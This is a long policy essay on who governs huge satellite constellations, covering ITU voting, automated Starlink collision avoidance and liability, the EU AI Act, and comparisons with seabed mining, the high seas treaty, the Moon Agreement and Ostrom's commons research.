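Each of the ITU's 194 member states has one vote. This protects small countries but represents people very unequally. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so a Tuvaluan's share of a vote is over 100,000 times an Indian's. The 98 least populous members could form a majority, though they have less than 5% of the world's people.

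States do vote on some matters. Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that they re-elected her in Doha with 164 of 173 votes. But they usually decide rules by consensus, and a state can opt out of a rule it dislikes. Even if every other member agreed to Brazil's plan, the United States could refuse to be bound by it. The others could still adopt the plan among themselves, unlike at COPUOS, but a limit on constellations would achieve little without the country that licenses the largest ones.

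The ITU also has more than 1,000 members that are not states, mostly companies but also universities and civil society groups. These members cannot vote on treaty changes, but they can take part in the technical studies that governments base their decisions on, and governments often include company staff in their delegations. Regulators could hardly write sensible rules without the companies, because the companies know how the equipment works. But a company with billions of dollars at stake can pay engineers to attend meetings for four years, while a small country may send one or two officials to follow the whole agenda.

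Citizens have no seat at the ITU, so a resident of Inuvik who wanted to object to a filing would have to persuade the Canadian government to do it for her. The government also has reason to protect operators' freedom, because Canada is home to Telesat, a satellite operator with plans for its own low-orbit constellation. Even if the government took up her case, it would have to object on grounds of radio interference, because the ITU's procedure does not cover complaints about the view of the sky.

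Radio astronomers have a better position than optical astronomers. The Radio Regulations recognise radio astronomy as a service and protect some of its frequencies. But the regulations only cover frequencies below 3,000 GHz, and visible light starts at about 400,000 GHz. An observatory can therefore seek protection under them from a satellite's radio signals, but not from the sunlight the satellite reflects.

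States also do not always speak for the people who live in them. Iran's government wants to keep Starlink out, but many Iranians use it to get around censorship. In 2023 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran's government and asked the United States and Norway, which had both filed for Starlink, to disable the terminals in Iran, but the service continued. SpaceX probably served the Iranians who depended on Starlink better than their representatives at the ITU did, though its interests and theirs might differ on satellite brightness.

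### Why lasers weaken the ITU's hold

The ITU can influence satellites because they need radio, but orbital data centres can send most of their data by laser. Satellite lasers commonly operate at about 200,000 GHz, far above the limit of the Radio Regulations, so operators do not have to file for them. The lasers' narrow beams also rarely interfere with each other.

Starmind's backup radio links have no protection from interference, so the threat of losing priority on the ITU's register matters little to it. The threat is more serious for Starlink, because millions of customers connect to it by radio and Starmind would depend on it to send results to the ground. But the same Starlink links can carry results from a hundred data centres or a hundred thousand, as long as the results are small enough, so the amount of spectrum SpaceX uses is a very poor guide to how many satellites are overhead.

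ITU members could still attach conditions to the backup frequencies, such as a limit on the number of satellites. But if a future operator controlled its satellites entirely by laser, it might not have to file anything with the ITU, even for a million satellites.

### What a country can refuse

A government's most direct power over a foreign constellation is to refuse it access to the national market. It can withhold licences for ground stations, customers' terminals or the whole service, or attach conditions to them. The FCC already does this with foreign systems.

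The public can be consulted on decisions about who may use radio frequencies. In April 2022 France's highest administrative court cancelled Starlink's licence to use French frequencies because the regulator had not consulted the public. The regulator then held a consultation and licensed Starlink again two months later, so consulting residents did not change whether Starlink could operate.

Viasat wants governments to go further by requiring proof that a constellation can share frequencies with others and by approving satellites in stages. African states' proposals for a 2025 ITU development conference also called for operators to notify governments before satellites operate over their territory, and for mutual consultation and consent before a service starts.

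Refusal is not always easy to enforce. A terminal is small enough to smuggle, and because Starlink satellites pass data to each other by laser, they can serve a country that has no ground station. When India objected to the unlicensed service in 2021, Elon Musk replied that governments could "shake their fist at the sky". SpaceX later backed down under pressure from India, where it hoped to win customers.

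Even when a country succeeds in refusing a satellite service, it blocks only the service. Planes need permission to enter a country's airspace, but satellites can pass overhead without it because no country owns the space above its territory. If Brazil banned Starlink, Brazilians would lose an internet service and Starmind would still cross their sky.

A country could threaten a ban to bargain over the satellites. Brazil could, for example, license Starlink only if SpaceX kept Starmind fainter than magnitude 7. SpaceX would then weigh the cost of dimming its satellites against the income it would lose. If Brazil has a million customers who each pay $400 a year, that income is $400 million a year, or only $400 for each of a million satellites. Dimming a satellite the size of a large house might well cost more. The European Union or a group of large countries acting together could threaten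 a much greater loss. Rwanda could not, and if its threat failed, the ban would mostly hurt the Rwandans who relied on Starlink.

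## Who answers when software makes the decision?

A country can refuse Starlink's internet service, but the satellites still pass overhead. Software on board chooses most of their manoeuvres within limits that people set, and those choices affect other countries' satellites and astronauts. Starmind would need similar software for a fleet about 90 times as large.

### How a Starlink satellite decides to move

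In 2023, Hejduk, Miller and other NASA and SpaceX engineers described how SpaceX's satellites avoid collisions in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*. SpaceX gives each satellite a route to follow, or a small box of space to stay in, and the satellite plans its own thruster burns. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compares operators' planned paths with its catalogue of objects in orbit and sends out warnings of close approaches. The warnings cover a wide area, so each satellite receives a rough map of its neighbours.

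About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and checks the next 48 hours for possible collisions. If the risk is too high, the software tries other paths until it finds one that is safe enough, then sends the new plan to the ground.

The software now moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, according to the half-yearly report that SpaceX (2026) sent to the FCC in July. The industry standard is 1 in 10,000, a risk about 330 times as high. SpaceX's staff chose the threshold, and the company told the FCC in 2021 that humans keep an oversight role, but nobody has to approve each manoeuvre.

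Starlink satellites made 207,152 of these manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. They had made 148,696 in the previous six months, as Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. If a million Starmind satellites each made 40 manoeuvres a year, as Starlink satellites do now, the total would be more than one every second. The rate could be higher, because doubling the satellites in an orbit roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide.

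People could not review that many decisions, and waiting for them could be dangerous. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, an account of its own tracking system, describes a case from late 2025 in which another operator's satellite changed course without warning. Its expected distance from a Starlink satellite fell from 9,000 metres to about 60, with five hours left before their closest approach. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour, and SpaceX says that requiring human approval might have led to failure.

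Automation still leaves some risk of collision. Hugh Lewis, whose study of debris found Starmind above the runaway threshold, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, which adds up over a million manoeuvres. That figure may be too high, since Starlink satellites now manoeuvre when the risk is lower than that. But if each manoeuvre left a risk of 3 in 10 million, a million of them would still carry a 26% chance of at least one collision.

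SpaceX also reported 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19, information about the other object was late, inconsistent or inaccurate, and in the other three a US government website that distributes warnings was down. The software therefore depends heavily on what others share. SpaceX says it encountered 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026 and only about half of their operators shared flight paths, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026).

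### Aeolus: whose turn to move?

On 2 September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of Starlink 44. ESA had contacted SpaceX five days earlier, and within a day SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move its satellite. The risk of collision was then about 1 in 50,000, too low for either operator to act. It later rose to about 1 in 1,000, and ESA raised Aeolus's orbit by 350 metres (ESA, 2019).

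SpaceX said afterwards that a bug in its paging system had stopped the operator on duty from seeing the later messages, and that it would otherwise have agreed with ESA on whose satellite should move. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver* quotes the statement.

ESA knew whom to contact, but there was no rule for which satellite had to give way. Krag, who was ESA's head of space safety, has written that operators have no duty even to respond to each other. He said nobody was at fault over Aeolus and called for more automation. That seems right, since the problem was a missed message between people. SpaceX's early refusal even helped, because ESA could plan its manoeuvre knowing that Starlink 44 would stay on course. Six years later, operators still often made these arrangements by email, according to the Hoover Institution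 (2025).

SpaceX now usually moves its own satellites to avoid those of other operators. Outside special agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest six months. Starlink satellites made 1,809 manoeuvres, about ten a day, to avoid a single Chinese satellite. This is considerate, but SpaceX set the policy without other countries' involvement.

### China's space station: how close is too close?

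In December 2021 China complained to the UN that its space station had twice moved that year to avoid Starlink satellites. According to its diplomatic note, *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2021), the station moved on 1 July to avoid a satellite that had descended from about 555 km to 382 km, close to the station's altitude. It moved again on 21 October because another satellite was manoeuvring continuously and China could not predict where it would go. China cited the duty to report dangers to astronauts and reminded other countries that a state is responsible for its companies' activities in space.

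The United States replied in January 2022 through its Permanent Mission to the United Nations. The mission's *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022) says that US Space Command did not find a high probability of collision in either case, so it sent no emergency warning. It adds that the United States knew of no attempt by China to contact the American authorities or SpaceX about the encounters before complaining to the UN. China's foreign ministry disputed this, saying officials had emailed the American side several times after the encounters and received no reply. A Chinese spokesman also told reporters that the United States could not alone set the threshold for an emergency, according to Breaking Defense.

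The astronomer Jonathan McDowell checked the complaint against public orbit data. *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (The Space Review, 2022) reports that he found both encounters had happened and that the satellites would have passed within about a kilometre of the station if it had not moved. His distances may be consistent with the American account, because a close pass can have a low calculated probability of collision when the positions are uncertain. The two governments never published a shared estimate of the danger.

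With Aeolus, the operators were in contact but had no rule on who should move. China and the United States disagreed about whether anyone had made contact. McDowell also found that the first Starlink satellite seemed to have made a small avoidance burn at about the same time as the station maneuvered. If two spacecraft maneuver without coordination, they can move into each other's path.

Both sides later became more open. China began publishing its station's orbit daily in February 2022. Two months later, SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) set out a policy to give crewed stations of any country the right of way. Starlink's planned routes now avoid a zone extending 1,000 km ahead of and behind each station, 40 km to each side, and 5 km above and below. In October 2025, a NASA official announced that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a possible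 collision for the first time and offered to move its own satellite, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*.

That December, SpaceX made much the same complaint China had made in 2021. A spacecraft from a Chinese launch had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX said it knew of no attempt to coordinate beforehand (*Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*).

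The problem is harder when software controls both satellites. Hejduk and colleagues concluded that existing arrangements could not safely handle two automated fleets in the same orbits, because each might change course before the other received its plans. NASA and SpaceX designed an experiment with four NASA satellites in which a shared computer system compared planned paths quickly and let operators claim responsibility for moving. Such a system could establish whom to contact and who gives way, but only for operators that join it.

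### From the software to the state

Suppose a Starmind satellite dodges a piece of debris and hits a Canadian satellite. Canada cannot claim against the software, because software has no legal personality, which means it cannot own money, sign a contract or appear in court. The law treats it as equipment that SpaceX uses. SpaceX holds the licence, and the space treaties make the United States responsible for SpaceX's activities in space. The space lawyers Martin and Freeland point out that a state keeps control over a space object it registers, even if AI is on board.

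The chain of responsibility is therefore clear in principle, but for damage in space Canada would still have to prove fault. The Liability Convention does not define "fault", and the law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the term's legal history points to human failings, such as negligence. If nobody chose the manoeuvre, Canada would have to look for an earlier human mistake.

| Who | What they decided | What could count as fault |
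|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's engineers | The risk threshold, the data the software uses and how to test it | A choice that a careful operator would not have made |
| SpaceX's managers | Whether to keep flying after earlier failures | Ignoring a known problem |
| The US government | What to license and how to supervise it | Failing to supervise the company properly |
| The Canadian operator | Whether to share its satellite's path | Withholding data, which could weaken Canada's claim |

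Much of the evidence would be in SpaceX's records. Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, writes that systems that learn from data can behave unpredictably even when their original settings are known. Starlink's documented method instead compares a calculated risk with a fixed threshold. With good records, investigators could probably reconstruct why a satellite moved, perhaps more easily than they could a person's judgement.

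Fault for a collision in space is hard to prove even without AI. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026) calls fault-based liability "nearly inoperative in practice", because tracking before a collision is too poor to show which object and operator were at fault. Better tracking would help Canada whether a person or software had chosen the manoeuvre.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible only for what they can control, and control requires some ability to predict what a machine will do. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. Blaming them would then be unfair because, in his words, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" (*The Start Button Problem*, 2025). According to *The AI Criminal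 Mastermind* (2026), he concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes no one is responsible.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, at one end of the debate and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope, at the other. Others fall between them. Daniel Tigard emphasises the duty to put things right afterwards. Trystan Goetze argues that people can take responsibility for a machine's actions because they are closely tied to it, much as parents may answer for what a child has done.

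The deflationists have a good answer on compensation. An employer can owe money for an employee's mistake without having foreseen it, and a launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. A similar rule for collisions in space would remove the need to find a person at fault. Matthias's argument also fits Starlink poorly. SpaceX cannot predict all its satellites' manoeuvres years ahead, but it knows the rule that produces them and can change it.

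The wish to blame someone is harder to satisfy. John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish a wrongdoer but cannot find anyone who deserves it. Studies cited in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people do hold AI systems responsible, though less than they hold humans responsible. These findings about people's reactions don't show that a machine can deserve punishment.

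Several parties can also share responsibility until each has very little. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) imagines a crewless ship that loses contact with its remote operator. Its AI system takes over and fails to avoid another vessel, whose crew had expected it to follow the rules of the sea. Several of that crew die. The remote operator, the software's developers and whoever maintained the connection could each blame someone else. In orbit, the licence at least names one company that is accountable.

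The gap would be more serious if there were no operator to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI agent that keeps running after its owner dies, and another whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. According to the same paper, there is no technical obstacle to an AI trading shares without human approval through bank accounts it controls. Some scholars have proposed making such systems legal persons that could be sued. But a victim would gain little from suing software that has no money, and companies could use the software's legal status to shield themselves from claims. Requiring a named owner and insurance would be more useful.

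### Approving growth in advance

Responsibility is also hard to trace when one approval covers many years of growth. The public had until 6 March 2026 to comment on Starmind, and SpaceX has until November 2040 to finish launching it. In between, the company can decide when to add satellites and which permitted orbits to fill, without asking the FCC for a new hearing each time. It could leave some of those choices to software, and the same licence would cover them.

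The FCC's new satellite rules extend this approach and presume approval. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) gives most systems a default licence of 20 years, and the public typically gets 15 days' notice of an application. A company can also get one nationwide licence for ground stations with the same characteristics, then register individual sites later. Someone who lives near one of those sites might have had no reason to comment on the licence application, though local planning rules may still give that person a say.

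Advance approval has advantages. If each rocket carried 33 satellites, launching a million would take about 30,000 flights, and holding a full hearing before each would be impractical. Investors also need to know that a company can complete its project. But a regulator that approves the whole plan at once has to judge every satellite, including the last, on the evidence available before any are launched.

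Regulators still have to decide on Starmind's debris plan and launches, which gives them another chance to look at the project, but neither decision is a general review of whether to add more satellites.

### How much does AI already decide?

Software already plans part of Starlink's deployment. SpaceX's 2022 memo describes an algorithm that finds the best date for each satellite to leave its temporary orbit for its assigned place in the constellation. In the memo's example, the climb takes 43 days, and groups bound for neighbouring orbits leave about ten days apart. The constellation's size and layout are fixed before the algorithm runs.

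Software already makes some decisions in data centres and electricity markets. Since 2018, Google has let AI control the cooling in some of its data centres, within limits that its engineers set. Tesla's Autobidder software buys and sells electricity for large batteries, and can make individual purchases without a person approving each one. In 2025 Google and PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, announced that they would develop AI tools to help people more quickly process applications to connect new power plants.

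People still make the final decision on large projects. There seems to be no public case of AI choosing a data centre site, signing a long-term power contract or ordering a satellite launch on its own authority.

### What the law asks of automated decisions

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most detailed general rules. It treats AI systems as high-risk when they are safety components in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is one example. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep automatic records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them, but those people do not have to approve every decision.

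These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The Act's high-risk rules probably would not cover Starlink's collision avoidance. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, and EU law lists space separately from digital infrastructure. The Act regulates how safely a system works but does not give anyone a say in whether a company builds another data centre or launches another satellite.

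Even inside the EU, these rules give outsiders less than they might expect. For some high-risk systems, the Act requires certain users to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and lets people ask for an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. Both provisions exclude critical infrastructure. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a regulator, but the complaint does not entitle them to a hearing or compensation.

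A separate EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. People can claim for injury or damaged property, though not for a brighter sky, and they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If an AI system or other product is too complex for them to prove a defect, a court can presume one, provided they show it is likely.

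Both laws can apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and the AI Act can also apply when someone uses a foreign system's output there. Because their protection is tied to the European market, a resident of Inuvik would get little help from either if an American company's software added satellites over her town. The United States has no comparable general law on automated decisions in infrastructure, so she would have to rely on the conditions in the company's FCC licence.

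## Have other global commons given absent people a seat?

A resident of Inuvik has no vote when the FCC considers an American satellite constellation, and only her government can speak for her at the ITU. States have offered outsiders more on the deep seabed, whose minerals they made the common heritage of mankind. Under this legal status, a resource belongs to no state and an institution manages it for the benefit of all.

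### Who runs the deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned that a few rich countries could soon take the minerals of the ocean floor for themselves. The main attraction is potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the rights to seabed minerals outside any country's jurisdiction to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) acts on mankind's behalf. A company that wants to mine them needs a contract with the ISA and sponsorship from a member state, whereas a company that wants to operate in orbit needs permission from only one country.

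Each of the International Seabed Authority's roughly 170 members has one vote in its assembly. The assembly elects a council of 36 states, which approves contracts and drafts the rules.

| Council seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals |
| 4 | The biggest investors in seabed mining |
| 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals, including at least two developing countries |
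| 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as islands and countries without a coast |
| 18 | Countries chosen to balance the world's regions |

The exporters have seats because seabed mining could lower the price of the minerals they mine on land. This is close to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea of giving people power in proportion to their stake, except that the stakes are national and economic. No seats are reserved for fishing communities or for people who care about deep-sea life. Campaign groups can attend and speak as observers, and Pacific Islanders have addressed meetings as members of those groups' delegations.

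If the council cannot reach consensus, most of its important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority within any one of four blocs can stop them. The importers, investors and exporters each form a bloc, and the developing countries in the other two groups form the fourth. Three importers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want.

Mining plans are much harder to stop. Once the ISA's commission of legal and technical experts recommends a plan, the council must approve it unless two-thirds of its members vote against it, including a majority in every bloc. Two of the four investor states could save a plan that all 34 other members opposed. Like the FCC's "default to yes", this rule protects companies from political delay and puts the burden on objectors.

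### Reserved areas and shared profits

The convention also tries to reserve some of the seabed for latecomers. A company from a rich country that wants to explore for nodules has to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The ISA then chooses one half and reserves it for developing countries or for a mining company of its own. This gives the applicant a reason to divide the area fairly, since it may otherwise end up with the worse half.

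Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which has explored a reserved area since 2011. But The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns NORI. Like Tonga when it leased out its orbital positions, Nauru turned its reserved share into income and influence, while a foreign company supplied the money and would keep most of the profit.

The ISA must also share the financial benefits of mining fairly among countries. Commercial mining has not begun, so there is nothing to share yet, and members have not agreed on a formula. If royalties came to $100 million a year, an equal split would give each person in the world slightly more than one cent a year. A common fund for a purpose such as ocean research would probably do more good, but the people it was meant to benefit would then depend on whoever ran it.

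Progress has been slow. The ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments support a moratorium on mining in international waters until scientists know more about the risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Rules for commercial mining need consensus in the council, which gives those governments a strong bargaining position. The German news report *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) says the ISA's 2026 session ended without agreement on the rules. This delay is a success for opponents of mining, but a company that has spent 15 years exploring could fairly complain that it still has no decision.

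### Who can take the ISA to court

Companies that hold contracts with the ISA can sue it before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, did so in June 2026, while the ISA was investigating whether they had broken their contracts. NORI wanted the judges to suspend the investigation. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, describes these as the first contentious proceedings the chamber had heard.

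The Seabed Disputes Chamber declined to suspend the inquiry. In an order of 18 July, it unanimously told the ISA to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) also records the ISA's promise to treat NORI's request for a longer contract fairly. The ISA's council, which met from 13 to 24 July, extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The contract was apparently NORI's, which was due to expire on 22 July.

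The judges protected the company without taking over the ISA's job of deciding what NORI may do. But a Pacific fisher who feared that mining would harm her catch could not have brought a case, because the chamber is open only to member states, the ISA and its contractors. She would again need a government to act for her.

### The American way around the ISA

The United States helped negotiate the 1982 convention but refused to sign it, mainly because the seabed rules would have limited production and required companies to share their technology. In 1994 other countries dropped most of the terms the United States disliked and guaranteed it a council seat if it joined. The Senate has never approved the convention, and the United States takes part in ISA meetings only as an observer.

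The United States has its own seabed mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. NOAA issued exploration licences in 1984, but nobody went on to mine commercially. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining under American law, and The Metals Company applied through a US subsidiary within days.

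In January 2026 NOAA began allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Eligible companies no longer have to explore for a long period before seeking a mining permit, according to JD Supra's *A New Era for Deep Sea Mining*. The Metals Company's combined application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, compared with about 25,000 in its first mining application in 2025 (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*).

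NOAA had not approved any mining under this application by early December 2026. It expected to decide by the middle of the month whether to certify the application, which means confirming that the company and its plans meet the law's basic requirements. Certification would only start the final environmental review and another round of public comment, as Hupp (2026) explains in *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) instead describes the decision as one on the permit itself. The company had earlier expected the whole process to finish by the end of March 2027.

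NOAA has already certified another application from the same company, for exploration only. Two conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) alleges that NOAA failed to publish any of the relevant materials, including studies of the effects. A separate sale of mining leases in November covered 31.5 million acres of US federal waters, where the ISA has no authority, as Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*.

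Foreigners could comment on the combined application, but the arrangements did not suit them well. According to NOAA's notice, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), comments had to be in English to be sure of consideration. The single online hearing lasted two hours and gave each speaker three minutes, enough time for at most 40 people worldwide.

Even so, this is a better hearing than the FCC gave on Starmind. People had 60 days to send written comments, and NOAA must study the environmental effects before it decides. NOAA had already asked for comments on an earlier version of the application, and it opened a new comment period when the company replaced that version. The FCC did not do so after SpaceX's May update.

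### Can other countries stop it?

Countries disagree about whether the United States may do this. The United States holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, and that a country outside the convention does not need the ISA's permission. Many ISA members reply that the seabed's common heritage status now binds all countries. The convention forbids its members to recognise any claim to seabed minerals that bypasses the ISA.

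That gives other countries some influence over a project that depends on them. The Metals Company is considering a Japanese plant to process its first nodules, and Hupp reports that Japan's government plans to cover up to half the cost of adapting it. Japan belongs to the ISA, and if it applied the convention strictly, it would have difficulty accepting nodules mined under an American permit alone. The ISA can also pressure NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, because they still hold ISA contracts they could lose.

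So far this has not deterred companies. By October 2026 the areas claimed under American law rivalled the ISA's licences in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). The mining might do little harm. The Metals Company cites modelling in which most of the disturbed sediment settles within 10 metres of its machines' tracks. But if the damage spreads further, most of the countries that own the seabed in common will have had no vote on the mining.

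### The high seas treaty

A newer treaty covers the ocean outside any country's waters, known as the high seas, and the seabed below it. Countries agreed on the treaty in 2023, and it came into force on 17 January 2026. It lets members create protected areas by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus, although a member can opt out on limited grounds. It gives outsiders a right to information and a hearing on new projects but leaves the decision to one country.

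That country is the one with jurisdiction or control over the project. If the effects could be more than minor or short-lived, or if scientists know little about them, the country must check whether the project needs a full environmental assessment. The project needs one if there are reasonable grounds to think it could cause substantial pollution or significant harm.

The country then has to notify the public and consult states that the project might affect, especially nearby coastal states. The consultation must also be open to scientists, civil society, and Indigenous peoples and local communities with relevant traditional knowledge. The country must consider and respond to their substantive comments, and publish its report.

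If a member country decides that no assessment is necessary, other members can take their concerns to the treaty's scientific body, which can make recommendations but cannot overrule the decision. Some negotiators had wanted an international body to make the final decision. Others feared that this would let rivals delay research, cables and shipping, and they kept the decision with national governments.

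The treaty does not apply to satellites. If orbit had the same rules, the United States would have had to study Starmind's effects, notify Canada and reply to people in Inuvik, including Indigenous residents who use the stars in teaching or navigation. It could not have dismissed a serious comment about the night sky as outside its jurisdiction. But it could still have licensed all one million satellites if it judged that it had made all reasonable efforts to prevent serious harm.

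The United States would also have had to join the high seas treaty. It signed in 2023 but has not ratified, so the treaty's assessment rules do not bind it.

### Why few countries joined the Moon Agreement

Countries have already tried to extend common heritage to space. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon, the other planets and asteroids, and their natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Its members promise to set up an international system for managing these resources when mining is about to become feasible. Members would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and those that had contributed to the exploration.

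The agreement took effect in 1984, but it had only 17 members after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined. France and India signed but did not ratify.

One reason is that countries would have had to accept a system whose details nobody had worked out. A company could not tell whether it would pay a small royalty or hand over most of its profit. In the United States, the L5 Society, which promoted space settlement, lobbied hard against the agreement, arguing that it would deter private investment. The dispute over seabed mining was at its height, and American opponents saw the same terms in this treaty. The Senate never voted on the agreement.

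The Moon Agreement also offered its members very little. The seabed rules were part of a much larger bargain that gave coastal countries rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore and naval powers passage through straits, so a government that disliked the ISA could still want the rest. The Moon Agreement had no comparable benefits, and a country without rockets gained almost nothing by joining when the countries that had them ignored it.

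Since then, space powers have moved further away from common heritage. A 2015 US law lets American companies own the resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, principles launched by the United States and its partners in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Supporters argue that nobody will pay to develop lunar mining without secure rights to what they dig up, and that without an industry there would be nothing to share. That is a fair point about investment, but secure rights can coexist with a duty to pay royalties, as they do in mining on land.

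Even if every country had joined, the agreement would not have covered Starmind, because it leaves out orbits around the Earth.

### How the Saami Council stopped a balloon

People without a vote can sometimes stop a project. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned to launch a balloon from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test equipment for an experiment called SCoPEx. This first flight would release nothing. Later flights would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust some 20 km up, so the researchers could study how particles might reflect sunlight and cool the planet.

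The Saami Council represents organisations of the Saami, an Indigenous people of roughly 100,000 in northern Scandinavia and Russia. In February 2021, the council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee to ask it to stop the flight. They objected that the researchers had arranged the launch without talking to the Saami, and that the technology could have catastrophic effects and weaken efforts to cut emissions. By the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation had pulled out and the committee had recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

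The Saami Council had no legal veto, and even the right to be consulted about projects on Indigenous land is hard to apply to a balloon in the stratosphere. But the council had access to organisations that could say no and were willing to listen. The Swedish state owned the launch company, which made public opposition awkward for the company. Harvard had appointed a committee to consider how the experiment affected society, and the researchers had agreed to wait for its advice. The researchers also stood to lose little money if the launch was delayed.

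Few of these conditions apply to Starmind. SpaceX owns its rockets and launch sites, and it has not promised to wait for any outside committee's advice. It also expects large profits from moving quickly.

A refusal in Sweden could stop one careful, public experiment, but the council could not keep a less careful group from using the technology elsewhere. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. Mexico announced a ban the following January, and the company moved its launches to the United States.

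The Saami Council arguably also had too much influence. The test flight was very unlikely to harm anyone, and people in hot, poor countries may have the most to gain from knowing whether such cooling works. The council did not represent those people, and nobody asked them. It spoke with more authority on whether researchers should consult the Saami before using their homeland as a test site than on the much wider question of whether the world should study the technology at all.

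### Do users have to make the rules?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources without government control or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared irrigation systems, forests, pastures and fisheries, some of which had lasted for centuries, and found eight features that the durable ones tended to share. One was that most people subject to the day-to-day rules could help change them. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found general support for the importance of these features.

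Her example of the Swiss village of Törbel shows how this can work. Under a rule from 1517, villagers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check and tied each family's use to what its own land could support. An official who caught someone cheating could keep half the fine. The villagers voted on such rules themselves, so they knew why the limits existed and could adjust them when conditions changed.

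*Space Sustainability* applies seven of the eight principles to orbit. It proposes firm limits on use, independent monitoring, and penalties that start with warnings and increase for serious offences such as carelessly creating debris. It leaves out the principle that governments should respect users' right to organise, on the grounds that most of the mechanisms space needs go beyond national law.

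The usual objection is that Ostrom's cases were small and local. Each involved 50 to 15,000 people, who often lived near each other, depended on the resource and expected their children to depend on it too. Countries that share an orbit may be military rivals, and a company can leave the business or go bankrupt while its debris stays in orbit. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom herself and four colleagues warned that global commons involve more people and faster change, and that humanity has only one planet to experiment on, so it can't learn from others' failures as a village can.

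This objection is weaker for collisions. Only a handful of operators run very large constellations, fewer than the households in Törbel, and they all lose if an orbit fills with debris. They can see roughly what the others are doing. NASA and SpaceX's work on sharing flight paths is a small example of users making rules together. Rivalry between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle than the number of people involved.

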